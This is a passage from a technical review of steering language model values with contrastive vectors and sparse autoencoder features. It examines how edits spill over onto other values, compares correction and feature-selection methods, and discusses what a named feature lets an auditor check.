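| Feature | Answers against abortion | Answers against immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
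| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |
| Discrimination awareness | – | −25 |
| Immigration | – | +3.9 |

The anti-abortion feature moved answers about immigration more than five times as far as the immigration feature did. This may be because the immigration feature is weak, rather than because the anti-abortion feature is especially unspecific. The immigration feature's full label is about foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is narrower than opposition to immigration, and the feature could be active on texts that reject this idea as well as texts that endorse it.

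The left-wing feature lowered both shares, but this is hardly a side effect because the feature's label covers both issues. The neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, as expected of a model that favours neither side. Answering at random would also produce 50%, but the steered model's steady accuracy on MMLU makes that explanation less likely.

The gender bias awareness feature is a clearer case of spillover. It raised the age bias score by 13%, more than the 10% rise in gender bias mentioned earlier. The researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered versions with "he" and with "she". At a factor of 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. This helps explain the rise in gender bias, since the model had started to reason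 from the stereotype. It doesn't explain the rise in age bias, unless the feature makes the model rely more on stereotypes of every kind.

Some broad effects are welcome if the goal is to reduce bias in general. Turning up either of two features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower all nine of the bias scores in BBQ. With the second feature set to 5, the age score fell by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%. The neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ's questions. BBQ lets a model answer that the text doesn't give enough information, so a model that chose this option too often would show less bias but make more errors.

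### How specific the prompts were

Anthropic tested prompts but not a contrastive vector. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) describes five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and reports how often the model gave anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers under each. Subtracting the share of each kind of answer under a supportive prompt from its share under an opposed one gives figures comparable with those for the anti-abortion feature.

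| Change | Target issue | Other issue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 | 2.3 |
| Abortion prompts, strongly for to strongly against | +55.0 | +7.6 | 7.2 |
| Abortion prompts, generally for to generally against | +70.2 | +35.2 | 2.0 |
| Immigration prompts, strongly for to strongly against | +48.8 | +12.3 | 4.0 |
| Immigration prompts, generally for to cautious | +47.6 | +22.3 | 2.1 |

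Three of the prompt comparisons moved their target by about 50 points, as the feature did. They moved the other issue by 7.6, 12.3 and 22.3 points, while the feature moved it by 21.6. So the feature was no more specific than these prompts and may have been less specific.

The prompt result that looks best is partly an accident. The prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights produced anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the milder version. This unexpectedly high rate makes the gap between the two strong prompts small, but a prompt about abortion that changes a model's immigration answers this much is not specific. Anthropic concluded that prompting and feature steering were about equally specific, and that the experiments were too limited to settle the matter.

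### A causal graph of values

Kang and colleagues tried to map which values change together, so that a researcher could predict the side effects of an edit. For each model, they steered 25 features under 101 conditions (100 invented roles and one with no role), which produced 2,525 sets of scores on the 17 values.

They then ran the Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard method for inferring causes from correlations. It starts by linking every pair of values, then removes the link between any two that are independent after controlling for other values. It uses the pattern of the remaining links to turn some of them into arrows from cause to effect. If the finished graph has a path of arrows from resilience to positive coping, changing resilience should also change positive coping.

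The causal graph is probably best read as a summary of which scores tend to shift together. A model's answer about achievement can't cause its answer about empathy in a separate conversation. The algorithm also assumes that nothing outside the graph affects two values at once, but a role or a feature can easily do that.

Kang and colleagues tested the graph with 25 new roles and new questions. Whenever a value changed, they checked how often the values downstream of it on the graph also changed, and how often the other values did.

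| Model and method | Downstream values that changed | Other values that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, role prompts | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma 2B, features | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B, role prompts | 57% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 74% | 46% |

The graph helped predict which values feature steering would change in Llama but barely helped in Gemma. GPT-4o drew a second graph from Schwartz's theory, and in all four cases the values this graph predicted would change did so less often than the others. Either these models link their values differently from people or GPT-4o drew a poor graph.

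Kang and colleagues argue that features are precise mainly by counting how many values each method moved. On average, features moved 4.3 of the 17 values in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama, while role prompts moved 14.6 and 7.7.

These counts are weak evidence of specificity, because the two methods differed so much in strength and purpose. An edit with a weaker overall effect will move fewer values even if it is no more specific. The role prompt gives the model a name, a gender, a job and a personality type, so it should be expected to change more than one value. The feature edit was large, but it changed the activations on only the two words "your values".

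The counts also seem inconsistent. If role prompts moved 14.6 of Gemma's 17 values on average, about 85% of the other values should have moved whenever one did. The graph test found only 56 to 69%. Kang and colleagues counted any difference in score as a change, and the new roles answered fewer questions, so their scores probably tied more often. If so, the number of values that moved depends partly on the length of the questionnaire.

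A better comparison would have been with an instruction about a single value, such as "You are inclined to the value of" followed by its name and definition. Kang and colleagues tested such instructions against each value's most effective feature. In Gemma, features were better at raising a value and instructions at lowering it, while in Llama the reverse was true. But they didn't report how many other values the instructions changed, which a test of specificity needs.

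### Why vectors for different values look alike

Contrastive vectors for different values often point in nearly the same direction. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, built vectors for 21 workplace values, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation, in three chat models with 3.8 to 7 billion parameters. The average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors was 0.94 in Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini, and 0.91 in Mistral 7B.

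This happened because of the examples used to build the vectors. Each workplace scenario involved several values, and each pair contrasted a response that upheld all of them with one that violated all of them. The same pair could therefore be used for both the integrity and confidentiality vectors. All 21 vectors had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.99 with the overall direction from violating values to following them.

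Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, found the same problem with vectors built differently. They used 1,255 questions about climate and the environment and four values relevant to them: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. Each value's vector was the difference between the model's activations when prompted with a persona devoted to that value and its activations under a neutral prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, the similarity between vectors ranged from 0.54 for accuracy and social justice to 0.87 for social justice and future generations. Pan and colleagues think the part the vectors share makes the model more opinionated in general. That part may resemble the compliance direction that Han and colleagues found in vectors from prompted answers.

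This seems to clash with the finding of Abootorabi and colleagues that value vectors reproduce Schwartz's circle, in which opposing values should point in opposite directions. But they subtracted the average of all the vectors before comparing them. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, one for how opinionated the text is and one that runs from independence to conformity. If the vector for conformity is (3, 1) and the vector for independence is (3, −1), their cosine similarity is

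(3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

The average of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Vectors can therefore be nearly the same and still show the circle once their average is subtracted. But steering uses the original vectors, and the component for being opinionated accounts for nine-tenths of the squared length of (3, 1).

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested how steering towards each of their 20 values changed the model's answers about the other 19. Each question offered one answer that favoured the value and one that was neutral about it. They subtracted the average effect of the steering vector and the average change in the tested value from each of the 380 results, then grouped the pairs of values by distance on the circle.

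For methods that derive a direction from differences in activations, including contrastive vectors and a feature-based method, the effect tended to fall as the distance grew. The rank correlation for this decline ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 in the base version of Qwen3.5 9B and from 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B. For methods that train a vector on the desired answers, the correlation was at most 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama. The side effects of contrastive vectors are therefore partly predictable from psychology.

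Subtracting the averages hides how large those side effects are. If a vector raised all 19 other values by five points, the corrected results would show no spillover. One reason to suspect such a general rise is that people wrote most of the answers that favoured a value, while a language model wrote most of the neutral ones. A vector could therefore raise the score on every value by shifting the model towards human writing. The circle remained when the researchers had a model paraphrase all the answers, but they reported only the geometry for that test, not the effect of steering.

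### Removing the overlap from the vectors

Pan and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the overlap between vectors before steering. Once every value vector is scaled to length 1, the cosine similarities between them form a matrix G. Let w list the desired movement along each vector. The ordinary method multiplies each vector by its entry in w and adds the results, which moves the model by Gw instead of w. Using G⁻¹w as the multipliers moves it by w, because G × G⁻¹w = w.

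With two vectors d₁ and d₂ that have a similarity of 0.8, adding d₁ alone also moves the stream 0.8 units along d₂. The correction replaces d₁ with

(d₁ − 0.8d₂) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.78d₁ − 2.22d₂

The corrected edit moves the stream one unit along d₁ and not at all along d₂, but its length is 1.67 units instead of 1. If a researcher keeps the length at 1 to avoid damaging the model, the edit moves the stream only 0.6 units along d₁. This distance shrinks as the directions for the two values overlap more.

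A judge model compared steered and unsteered answers to the same question and determined which put more emphasis on a given value. A result of 50% means steering made no difference. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B, using difference-of-means vectors and vectors from principal component analysis.

| Vector | Corrected | More emphasis on the target | More emphasis on other values |
|---|---|---|---|
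| Difference of means | No | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Difference of means | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| Principal component | No | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Principal component | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% |

Pan and colleagues score each method by subtracting the last column from the one before it. The correction raised the difference-of-means score from 5.9 to 14.0 points, and they conclude that it removes spillover. But the uncorrected vector left the other values at 49.4% on average, very close to where they started, while the corrected vector lowered them to 42.9%. If a fall counts as a side effect, the corrected vector's average side effect was about seven points, as large as its effect on the target.

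The subtraction can produce a misleading score, as it did for future generations. The corrected vector for this value left its emphasis at 48.8%, slightly below the level for no effect, but its score was positive because the other three values fell further. The corrected principal component did better by the standard of this section, since it raised the target more than the uncorrected one and left the average of the others unchanged.

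Some decline in other values may be unavoidable with this kind of test. The answers had a fixed maximum length, so an answer with more about social justice has less room for economics. One tenant asked how to get a landlord to insulate a house. With the ordinary accuracy vector, the model's answer used cost savings and property value as arguments. With the corrected vector, its answer was to photograph the walls and measure the insulation. The second answer is closer to the target but omits the economic argument, which a tenant might have wanted.

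The gains were smaller in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised the score for the difference of means from 1.0 to 3.4 points. In the 3B model, a plain instruction to emphasise the target scored 16.9, not significantly different from the corrected vector's 14.0. Using both scored 27.7.

### Isolating one value in the examples

Mittal and colleagues tried to reduce side effects by improving the examples rather than changing the vectors directly. For each scenario, they gave the model one prompt that listed all the relevant values and another that left out the target value. They kept the two responses as a pair only if a judge model found that the first complied with the target value, the second did not, and both complied with at least half of the other values. This applies the earlier principle of matched pairs, with the other values among the things to hold constant.

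It reduced the average absolute cosine similarity between the vectors from 0.94 to 0.09 in Qwen, from 0.91 to 0.10 in Mistral and from 0.94 to 0.45 in Phi. But the resulting vectors did not control values independently. Mittal and colleagues steered with them on 16 new scenarios per value and divided the change in the target value by the average absolute change in the others. A specific edit would score well above 1, but the scores were −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. In Qwen and Mistral, steering towards a value made the model comply with it less on average.

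Noise may explain part of this. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, only 384 passed the checks in Qwen, 753 in Phi and 803 in Mistral. That averages 18 pairs for each of the 21 values in Qwen and fewer than 40 in the other models. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found that vectors built from so few examples vary widely. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions also pushes any two vectors towards a right angle, so a low similarity could mean that the vectors are pure or that they are mostly noise. Building each vector twice from separate examples would show which, because two pure vectors for the same value should be similar.

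The method was still useful in practice. Mittal and colleagues combined all the pairs into one general vector and added it alongside a prompt listing the relevant values. Compared with the prompt alone, this raised the share of scenarios in which the model complied with every value from 67.4% to 69.6% in Qwen, from 72.1% to 75.2% in Mistral, and from 60.5% to 72.6% in Phi. The gains in Qwen and Mistral were not statistically significant. This test measures overall compliance, so it doesn't require the vectors to be specific.

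### Editing fewer components

If dense vectors affect other values because they mix many things, editing a few selected components might reduce these side effects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, using neurons, the individual units in a model's own layers, instead of autoencoder features. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they trained a linear classifier and picked the neurons whose output directions were most similar or most opposed to the classifier's direction. They then strengthened or weakened each neuron depending on whether it supported or opposed the value on the current token. Inactive neurons stay inactive under this method, just as inactive features do when their level is multiplied.

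They compared this with Jin and colleagues' value vectors in Llama 3 8B, using 100 open-ended questions per value. Their measure of leakage from one value to another, say from achievement to power, is

leakage = (rise in power when steering towards achievement) / (rise in power when steering towards power)

Leakage measures how much steering towards one value raises another, relative to steering towards that other value directly, with any fall counted as zero. Averaged over all pairs of values, it was 0.673 for the vectors and 0.402 for the neurons. A larger share of the neurons' leakage than of the vectors' stayed within the same broad group of Schwartz's values.

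This comparison is less clear than it looks because the ratio divides by the rise in the target value. The vectors barely raised some values, including power and conformity, even when targeting them. Such small rises produce very large ratios, and a few of these could account for much of the vectors' average. The neuron edits were also stronger, although Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable in strength. The edits raised the share of answers favouring achievement from 6% to 52%, while the vector raised it to 28%.

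For a typical value with gains like those for achievement, the vectors would leak about 15 points (0.673 × 22) and the neurons about 18 (0.402 × 46). The neurons would still leak less per point of target effect, the relevant measure of specificity, but only if leakage grows in proportion to strength. Turning the neurons down until their target effect matched that of the vectors would have tested this directly.

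### Whether features spill over less than vectors

No published study seems to have compared the side effects of steering with a feature and with a contrastive vector when both shift the target value by the same amount. Anthropic and Kang and colleagues each compared features with prompts, and neither clamped a feature to a fixed level.

Abootorabi and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison, because their feature-based and contrastive vectors had similar target effects. In Qwen3.5 9B, the contrastive vectors raised the share of answers favouring the target value by 11.7 points and the feature-based ones by 10.0. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increases were 17.6 and 19.9 points. But the paper reported only the pattern of the side effects, not their size. The geometry of the feature-based vectors fitted Schwartz's circle slightly better in Qwen, while that of the contrastive vectors fitted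 it better in Llama, with a rank correlation of 0.50 against 0.42.

One result favours sparse dictionaries when the effect on the target is matched. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared a sparse autoencoder with an otherwise identical one whose penalty did not encourage sparsity. Steering with either brought the model's representation about equally close to the target, but without sparsity the representation moved up to 4.9 times as far relative to non-target classes. This held in three models. However, the researchers measured distances in the representation, not changes in the model's answers, and did not compare either autoencoder with a contrastive vector.

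The claim that features are more specific to a value than contrastive vectors remains untested. Anthropic suggested that a larger dictionary might have features with fewer side effects, but didn't test one.

### Impure directions or linked values

Better features could fix spillover only if it comes from a direction that mixes values. If a loyalty vector also contains some conformity, adding it will raise both, and a purer vector would avoid this. But the model may also link the two values in its later layers, so that anything that makes it more loyal makes it more conformist. In that case, no direction at the edited layer would raise loyalty alone.

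The general rise in all values seems to come from impure vectors rather than from links between the values inside the model. Mittal and colleagues got nearly identical vectors because of how they paired their examples, and different pairs gave different vectors. Pan and colleagues also found that a model can emphasise one value without the rest. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B a persona devoted to one of their four climate values, its answers to 20 questions scored 2.2 points higher on that value and 0.3 points lower on the others on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the four values were tightly linked inside the model, the personas should have raised them together.

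Spillover between closely related values looks more like the result of a link between those values in the model. The social justice persona raised the score for future generations by 0.9 points, although the persona for future generations raised social justice by only 0.05. In Claude 3 Sonnet, prompts about abortion shifted answers about immigration, which an impure decoder direction can't explain because prompts don't use one. The model presumably learned from its training text that opinions on the two subjects go together. However, a prompt can also bring in other issues. One prompt in favour of abortion rights included the phrase "minimal government interference", which bears on other political questions.

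Work on individual features suggests that even a clean direction may have several effects. Hoang and colleagues conclude from their results that steering with a feature for a fact may also change related answers. Yang, Wang and colleagues think that some leakage between neighbouring values is part of the structure of values and that no edit can remove all of it. Their results fit this view but don't establish it, because their neurons came from classifier directions that may have been impure.

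Both explanations predict that an ordinary contrastive vector will also shift values other than the target, so an experiment to distinguish them must vary the direction while keeping the effect on the target fixed. Suppose the target is loyalty, with conformity as a related value and hedonism as a distant one. A researcher could build many loyalty directions for one model: contrastive vectors from separately written sets of matched pairs, the same vectors after Pan and colleagues' correction, single sparse autoencoder features, and directions trained to raise loyalty while keeping conformity constant. The researcher would then set the strength of each direction so that they all raise loyalty by the same amount in the model's written advice on new questions.

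If conformity changes because the directions are impure, the size of the change should vary widely between directions, and the best ones should leave conformity almost unchanged. If the two values are linked, every direction that raises loyalty should raise conformity by at least some minimum amount. A poor search could also fail to find a direction that raises loyalty without raising conformity, so the experiment should include hedonism as a comparison. If the same training can separate loyalty from hedonism but never from conformity, a poor search is an unlikely explanation.

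A more direct test is to measure conformity in the later layers. A corrected edit does not move the residual stream along the conformity vector at the edited layer. If the stream has moved along a conformity vector several layers later, the layers in between have probably produced that shift from the change in loyalty. The researcher should check this with both contrastive vectors and classifiers, because Pan and colleagues found that the directions that best detect a value are almost at right angles to the ones that steer it. The researcher could then cancel the later shift with a second edit. If the model's advice still favours loyalty and its conformity returns to normal, the two values are linked but separable.

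## Vectors built from selected features

A researcher can also combine the two methods. They find which features differ between texts that express a value and texts that don't, drop the features unrelated to the value, and turn the rest back into a vector. Most tests of this approach have targeted topics, moods, languages or facts, so there is little evidence on how well it shifts values.

### Subtracting averages in the sparse code

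The basic recipe is the difference of means with one extra step. Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, call it sparse activation steering. The researcher runs each positive activation p and each negative activation q through the encoder, averages the sparse codes and subtracts:

Δ = mean z(p) − mean z(q)

Δ has one entry per feature, which is positive if the feature is more active on the positive examples. The researcher sets the unwanted entries to zero, multiplies each remaining entry by its decoder direction and adds the results:

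u = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δ_m d_m

If the researcher drops nothing, u is close to the ordinary contrastive vector v. Every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error, so

v = u + (mean error on positives − mean error on negatives)

Any improvement over v must therefore come from the features that the researcher drops or from leaving out the error.

Computing v first and then running it through the encoder can give misleading results, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors? (2024)*. The encoder was trained on activations, whereas v is a difference between activations. The encoder also can't produce negative levels, which are needed to represent any feature that is more active on the negative examples.

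The researcher can add u to the residual stream or edit the code directly. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) edits the code by adding a list of changes to it, setting any negative results to zero, decoding, and adding back the reconstruction error. For positive entries, this is the same as adding the decoded vector. A negative entry can't lower a feature below zero. An entry of −3 removes 2 units from a feature at level 2 and nothing from an inactive one, so it suppresses a feature only where it is active, much as clamping to zero does.

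### Removing formality from the vector

In the three-axis example, badly matched pairs gave v = (2, 0, 2), with equal amounts of the value and formality. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for each axis, with a decoder direction of length 1. The positive codes average (3, 1, 2) and the negative ones (1, 1, 0), so Δ is also (2, 0, 2). The researcher reads the labels, drops the formality feature and is left with u = (2, 0, 0). An edit of length 4 is now

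(4/2) × (2, 0, 0) = (4, 0, 0)

Adding the vector built from selected features moves the model 4 units towards the value and none towards formality. An edit of the same length along v moved it 2.83 units towards each. Well-matched pairs would have given the same result, but selecting features meant the researcher didn't have to rewrite any examples.

This works only if the dictionary has separate features for the value and for formality. Suppose it has no formality feature, only one for formal expressions of the value, with direction (0.71, 0, 0.71). That feature's entry in Δ is 2.83. Keeping it gives (2, 0, 2) again, and dropping it leaves the zero vector.

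The dictionary may also split the value across several features. If four narrow loyalty features each have an entry of 0.5 and the formality feature has an entry of 2, keeping the two largest entries gives (0.5, 0, 2). Formality then makes up 94% of the squared length, up from 50%. Dropping formality as well would leave only one kind of loyalty, perhaps loyalty to employers.

If the dictionary has no feature for the value at all, the value ends up in the reconstruction error, and u contains only formality. Subtracting the unwanted features from v avoids this, because v − (0, 0, 2) is still (2, 0, 0). *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) takes this approach:

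v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

The second term removes features whose descriptions look irrelevant. The third adds features that the examples may have missed but whose descriptions fit the target. Zhao, Wu and colleagues also treat the irrelevant features that varied examples bring in as noise to remove, in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025).

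### Aiming at a measured effect

Dropping features by label still assumes that a feature's decoder direction produces what its label describes. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured the effects instead. They steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model with a vector, let it write short texts, and ran those texts back through the model and the autoencoder. The effect of the vector is the change in each feature's average activation:

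y = mean z(steered text) − mean z(unsteered text)

One feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, so the clearest increases were in features for digits rather than months.

Chalnev and colleagues then measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger autoencoder, and fitted a linear formula to predict the effects of any vector x:

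ŷ = xM + b

Column M_j of the matrix M describes how x affects feature j, and b is the average change that steering causes whatever the direction. To raise feature j, their method, SAE-targeted steering, uses

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first term is the unit vector with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The second term counteracts the changes that any steering causes.

The formula doesn't directly prevent changes in other features. A pseudoinverse can do that by finding the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising feature j alone. It worked much worse, with an average score of 0.12 compared with 0.36 for s. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that M_j already accounts for side effects indirectly. They had scaled each of the 50,000 vectors to raise the model's prediction error by the same amount, so vectors that disturbed many features were scaled down more and appeared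 to affect each feature less.

The second term may also inflate the method's coherence score. Steering with −Mb alone, which is unrelated to the target, raised the judge's coherence score from about 0.64 to 0.72. It also filled the text with proper nouns, which may have raised the score without making the text more coherent. The other methods in the comparison did not get this boost. The increase is too small to explain the whole gap between methods, but it could matter more at strengths where the other vectors had begun to degrade the text.

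### Feature-guided activation additions

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, put the two ideas together. They compute Δ from contrasting examples and then filter it automatically:

1. They drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text.
2. They drop features that are most active on the marker at the start of a text.
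3. They keep the n largest positive entries, with n between 1 and 8.

This leaves a list t of wanted changes. Instead of decoding t, they use the matrix and average change from SAE-targeted steering:

s = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first filter might remove a formality feature without anyone having to read its label, since much ordinary text is formal. It might also remove a broad moral feature that the researcher wants to keep.

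Soo and colleagues kept some negative entries at first, but these often made steering worse. For praise, the positive features mostly concerned encouragement and admiration, while the negative ones ranged from crime to possessive pronouns. Leaving out negative entries could work well for steering values. For example, a security vector built only from positive entries should push the model away from freedom less than the ordinary contrastive vector does.

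The tests used nine goals in two Gemma 2 models, with an autoencoder of 16,384 features at layer 12. Each model continued the words "I think" for 33 tokens, and GPT-4o mini rated how well the text met the goal and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1, at the best steering strength.

| Method | 2B, average | 9B, average | 9B, Christian | 9B, conspiracy | 9B, London | 9B, weddings |
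|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector | 0.220 | 0.273 | 0.380 | 0.420 | 0.052 | 0.265 |
| One feature | 0.140 | 0.227 | 0.174 | 0.275 | 0.108 | 0.290 |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.365 | 0.347 | 0.306 | 0.320 | 0.341 | 0.571 |
| Feature-guided additions | 0.470 | 0.398 | 0.364 | 0.413 | 0.343 | 0.560 |

The combined method clearly did best in the smaller model, where it beat the contrastive vector on all nine goals. In the larger model, the contrastive vector scored slightly higher on four goals: Christian evangelism, conspiracy theories, anger and wanting to die. The first two are the closest of the nine to a worldview. Much of the combined method's advantage in the larger model came from weddings, London and praise.

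The contrastive vector was also built from poor examples. The published examples for love and for conspiracy theories have only ten short texts on each side, but a stable contrastive vector needs a few hundred. The negative examples for conspiracy theories include a complaint about a phone battery. Filtering probably helps most when the examples are this few and this loosely matched. Soo and colleagues also chose n on the same nine goals they used for the final scores.

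Filtering also did not stop strong steering from reducing MMLU accuracy. In the smaller model, accuracy stayed near normal with all four methods up to a strength of about 50, then fell quickly. The best strength for love was 80, well into the range that damaged accuracy.

The 9B model's dictionary had no feature for London alone, so Chalnev and colleagues combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. In their test, SAE-targeted steering scored 0.31 on the 9B model, compared with 0.54 on the 2B model, whose dictionary had a suitable feature. Combining related features can evidently make up for a missing landmark or city feature, but it is less clear which features someone would combine for a value such as loyalty.

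### Cultural norms and languages

Bounhar and colleagues tested steering on cultural norms, which are closer to values than weddings are. They asked Gemma 2 2B about everyday norms in countries that share a language, with and without naming the country. They compared an ordinary contrastive vector, the sparse difference of means and their own method, YaPO, which starts from zero and learns changes to the sparse code by training on preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the scores, in per cent, for the Portuguese-speaking countries.

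| Country | No steering | Contrastive vector | Sparse difference of means | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 19.9 | 42.0 | 19.9 | 39.1 |
| Mozambique | 20.2 | 36.9 | 46.0 | 32.1 |
| Portugal | 32.2 | 44.1 | 52.2 | 54.0 |
| Average | 24.1 | 41.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the results vary widely by country. The sparse difference of means beat the contrastive vector by eight or nine points for Mozambique and Portugal but had no effect for Brazil. The dictionary may represent Brazilian norms badly, though nobody tested this. YaPO avoided the failure for Brazil but did worse than both other methods for Mozambique.

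*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) used differences between sparse codes to control which language a model writes in. It subtracted the average code for 20 other languages from the average code for the target language. In Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders trained on 21 languages steered better on every measure than otherwise identical ones trained only on English. The gains were smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. The study did not steer with ordinary contrastive vectors, so it does not show whether using an autoencoder works better.

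An easy check can show when a sparse autoencoder may be poorly suited to steering. In one study of language vectors, researchers calculated how much of the variation among the vectors lay along a single shared direction, and took the remainder as a measure of how distinct the languages were. In the public Llama Scope dictionary, the languages were less distinct than in the residual stream at every layer, and steering had almost no effect. A researcher could run the same check on vectors for Schwartz's ten values. If the values are harder to tell apart in the sparse code than in the original activations, the dictionary has lost information that a contrastive vector would keep.

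### Training a feature for each chosen concept

A researcher can train a dictionary to contain the right feature, which an ordinary one may lack. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary autoencoder, then continued training it on labelled examples, reserving one feature for each concept on a list. The second stage adds three terms to the usual loss. One rewards the right reserved feature for being the most active, another penalises correlation between the reserved features and the rest, and the third requires the reserved features to contain enough information to predict the answer.

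The test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and made-up biographies of 1,000 people. The six concepts were facts such as birth date, employer and university. When the researchers asked for someone's birth date and added the university feature's direction, the model could answer with the person's university instead. These swaps succeeded 54% of the time at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10. In a second task that required combining two facts, the reserved features produced about four times as many successful swaps as an ordinary autoencoder's features.

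The penalty on correlation was essential for swaps. Without it, they succeeded less than 5% of the time, even though the right feature was still the most active on 69% of questions with unfamiliar wording. So even a feature trained on labels can detect a concept without steering the model towards it.

Reserving features for loyalty or care would make the search described earlier unnecessary, but it would again require labelled examples. The method also assumes that each text has one correct label, which suits a question about a birth date better than a dilemma in which loyalty, honesty and care all matter. Yang, Guo and colleagues see it as best suited to fields with well-defined concepts, such as biomedicine and law.

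### Does sparsity reduce drift?

All these methods are based on the assumption that a sparse code makes it easier to change one thing without changing others. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, steering with a sparse autoencoder disturbed the other targets less than steering with the non-sparse autoencoder described earlier, which seems to support this assumption.

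The targets were three kinds of path through a maze: short, long, and safe (keeping away from walls). The researchers averaged the sparse codes of example paths of each kind, then moved the model's code step by step towards one of the three averages. Drift is how much this changed the code's distance to the other two. Sparsity reduced drift most when the penalty was stronger.

But less drift made little difference to the paths. On about 3,000 test mazes per model, steering the sparse code succeeded at most 1.5 percentage points more often than the same procedure without an autoencoder. The gap was larger when changing the style of feedback on students' programs. GPT-4o recognised the intended style in 25.4% of answers with the sparse code, 21.1% with the same procedure without the autoencoder, and 22.2% with an ordinary contrastive vector.

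Unlike the other edits in this section, this one also changed the attention queries, which determine what information a token takes from earlier ones, rather than the residual stream. The result makes it more plausible that sparse edits towards one value would disturb others less, but it is far from a test of loyalty and conformity.

### Whether the combination keeps both strengths

Combining the two methods requires contrasting examples, as a contrastive vector does, and a good autoencoder for the right model and layer, as clamping does. But it lets the researcher remove a flaw in the examples that is visible in the feature labels.

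A vector built from selected features is harder to interpret than a single feature. The filtered list for praise in the smaller Gemma model had ten positive entries. The largest was a feature for sentence openers, and the fifth was for mathematical notation. The list for conspiracy theories included a feature for the word "the". A person checking these lists would have to decide whether each entry was an error or something the model needed. After the final step, the vector s isn't a weighted sum of the listed features' decoder directions, so the list describes the vector's intended effects rather than its components.

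YaPO's training objective doesn't penalize the number of features it changes, so its vectors are sparse only in the sense that they are defined over a sparse autoencoder's features. *SAE-SSV* (2025), by contrast, uses labelled data to choose a small set of features and changes only those.

The best evidence on steering values themselves still comes from Abootorabi and colleagues, who built feature-based vectors with sparse activation steering. Those vectors moved their targets about as far as contrastive vectors did. The ten-feature moral vectors of Yu and colleagues had steeper effects, but the comparison did not hold side effects equal.

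A researcher who can write well-matched pairs should therefore start with an ordinary contrastive vector, which gives (2, 0, 0) without a dictionary. The combination makes most sense when the examples can't be rewritten, as with answers sorted from real conversations, and a separate feature represents the unwanted difference. Even then, the researcher should test v and the filtered vector separately, at strengths that reduce the model's ability equally, and keep the filtered one only if it shifts the target value further or disturbs other values less.

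## What a named feature lets an auditor check

Some people would prefer features to contrastive vectors even if features steered values no better, because features have names. Suppose a company steers its advice chatbot towards loyalty, and an outside auditor has to check the edit. The auditor seems to know what the company did if it clamped a feature labelled "loyalty to family", whereas a contrastive vector would give the auditor only a list of several thousand numbers.

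How much the name helps depends on what the auditor wants to do with it. Calling an edit auditable can mean any of four things:

- someone can describe what the edit changes
- someone can predict its effects before running it
- someone can monitor, on each input, how active the feature or direction is
- another team can reproduce the edit and get the same results

These can come apart. An edit that anyone can reproduce exactly may still have effects that nobody can predict.

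### Describing the edit

An auditor can read a feature's label and the passages that activate it. With a contrastive vector, the auditor can search the examples used to build it for accidental differences, as Jin and colleagues did when they counted one-sided words. None of this material describes what steering will do, and a feature's effect can even change as the steering gets stronger.

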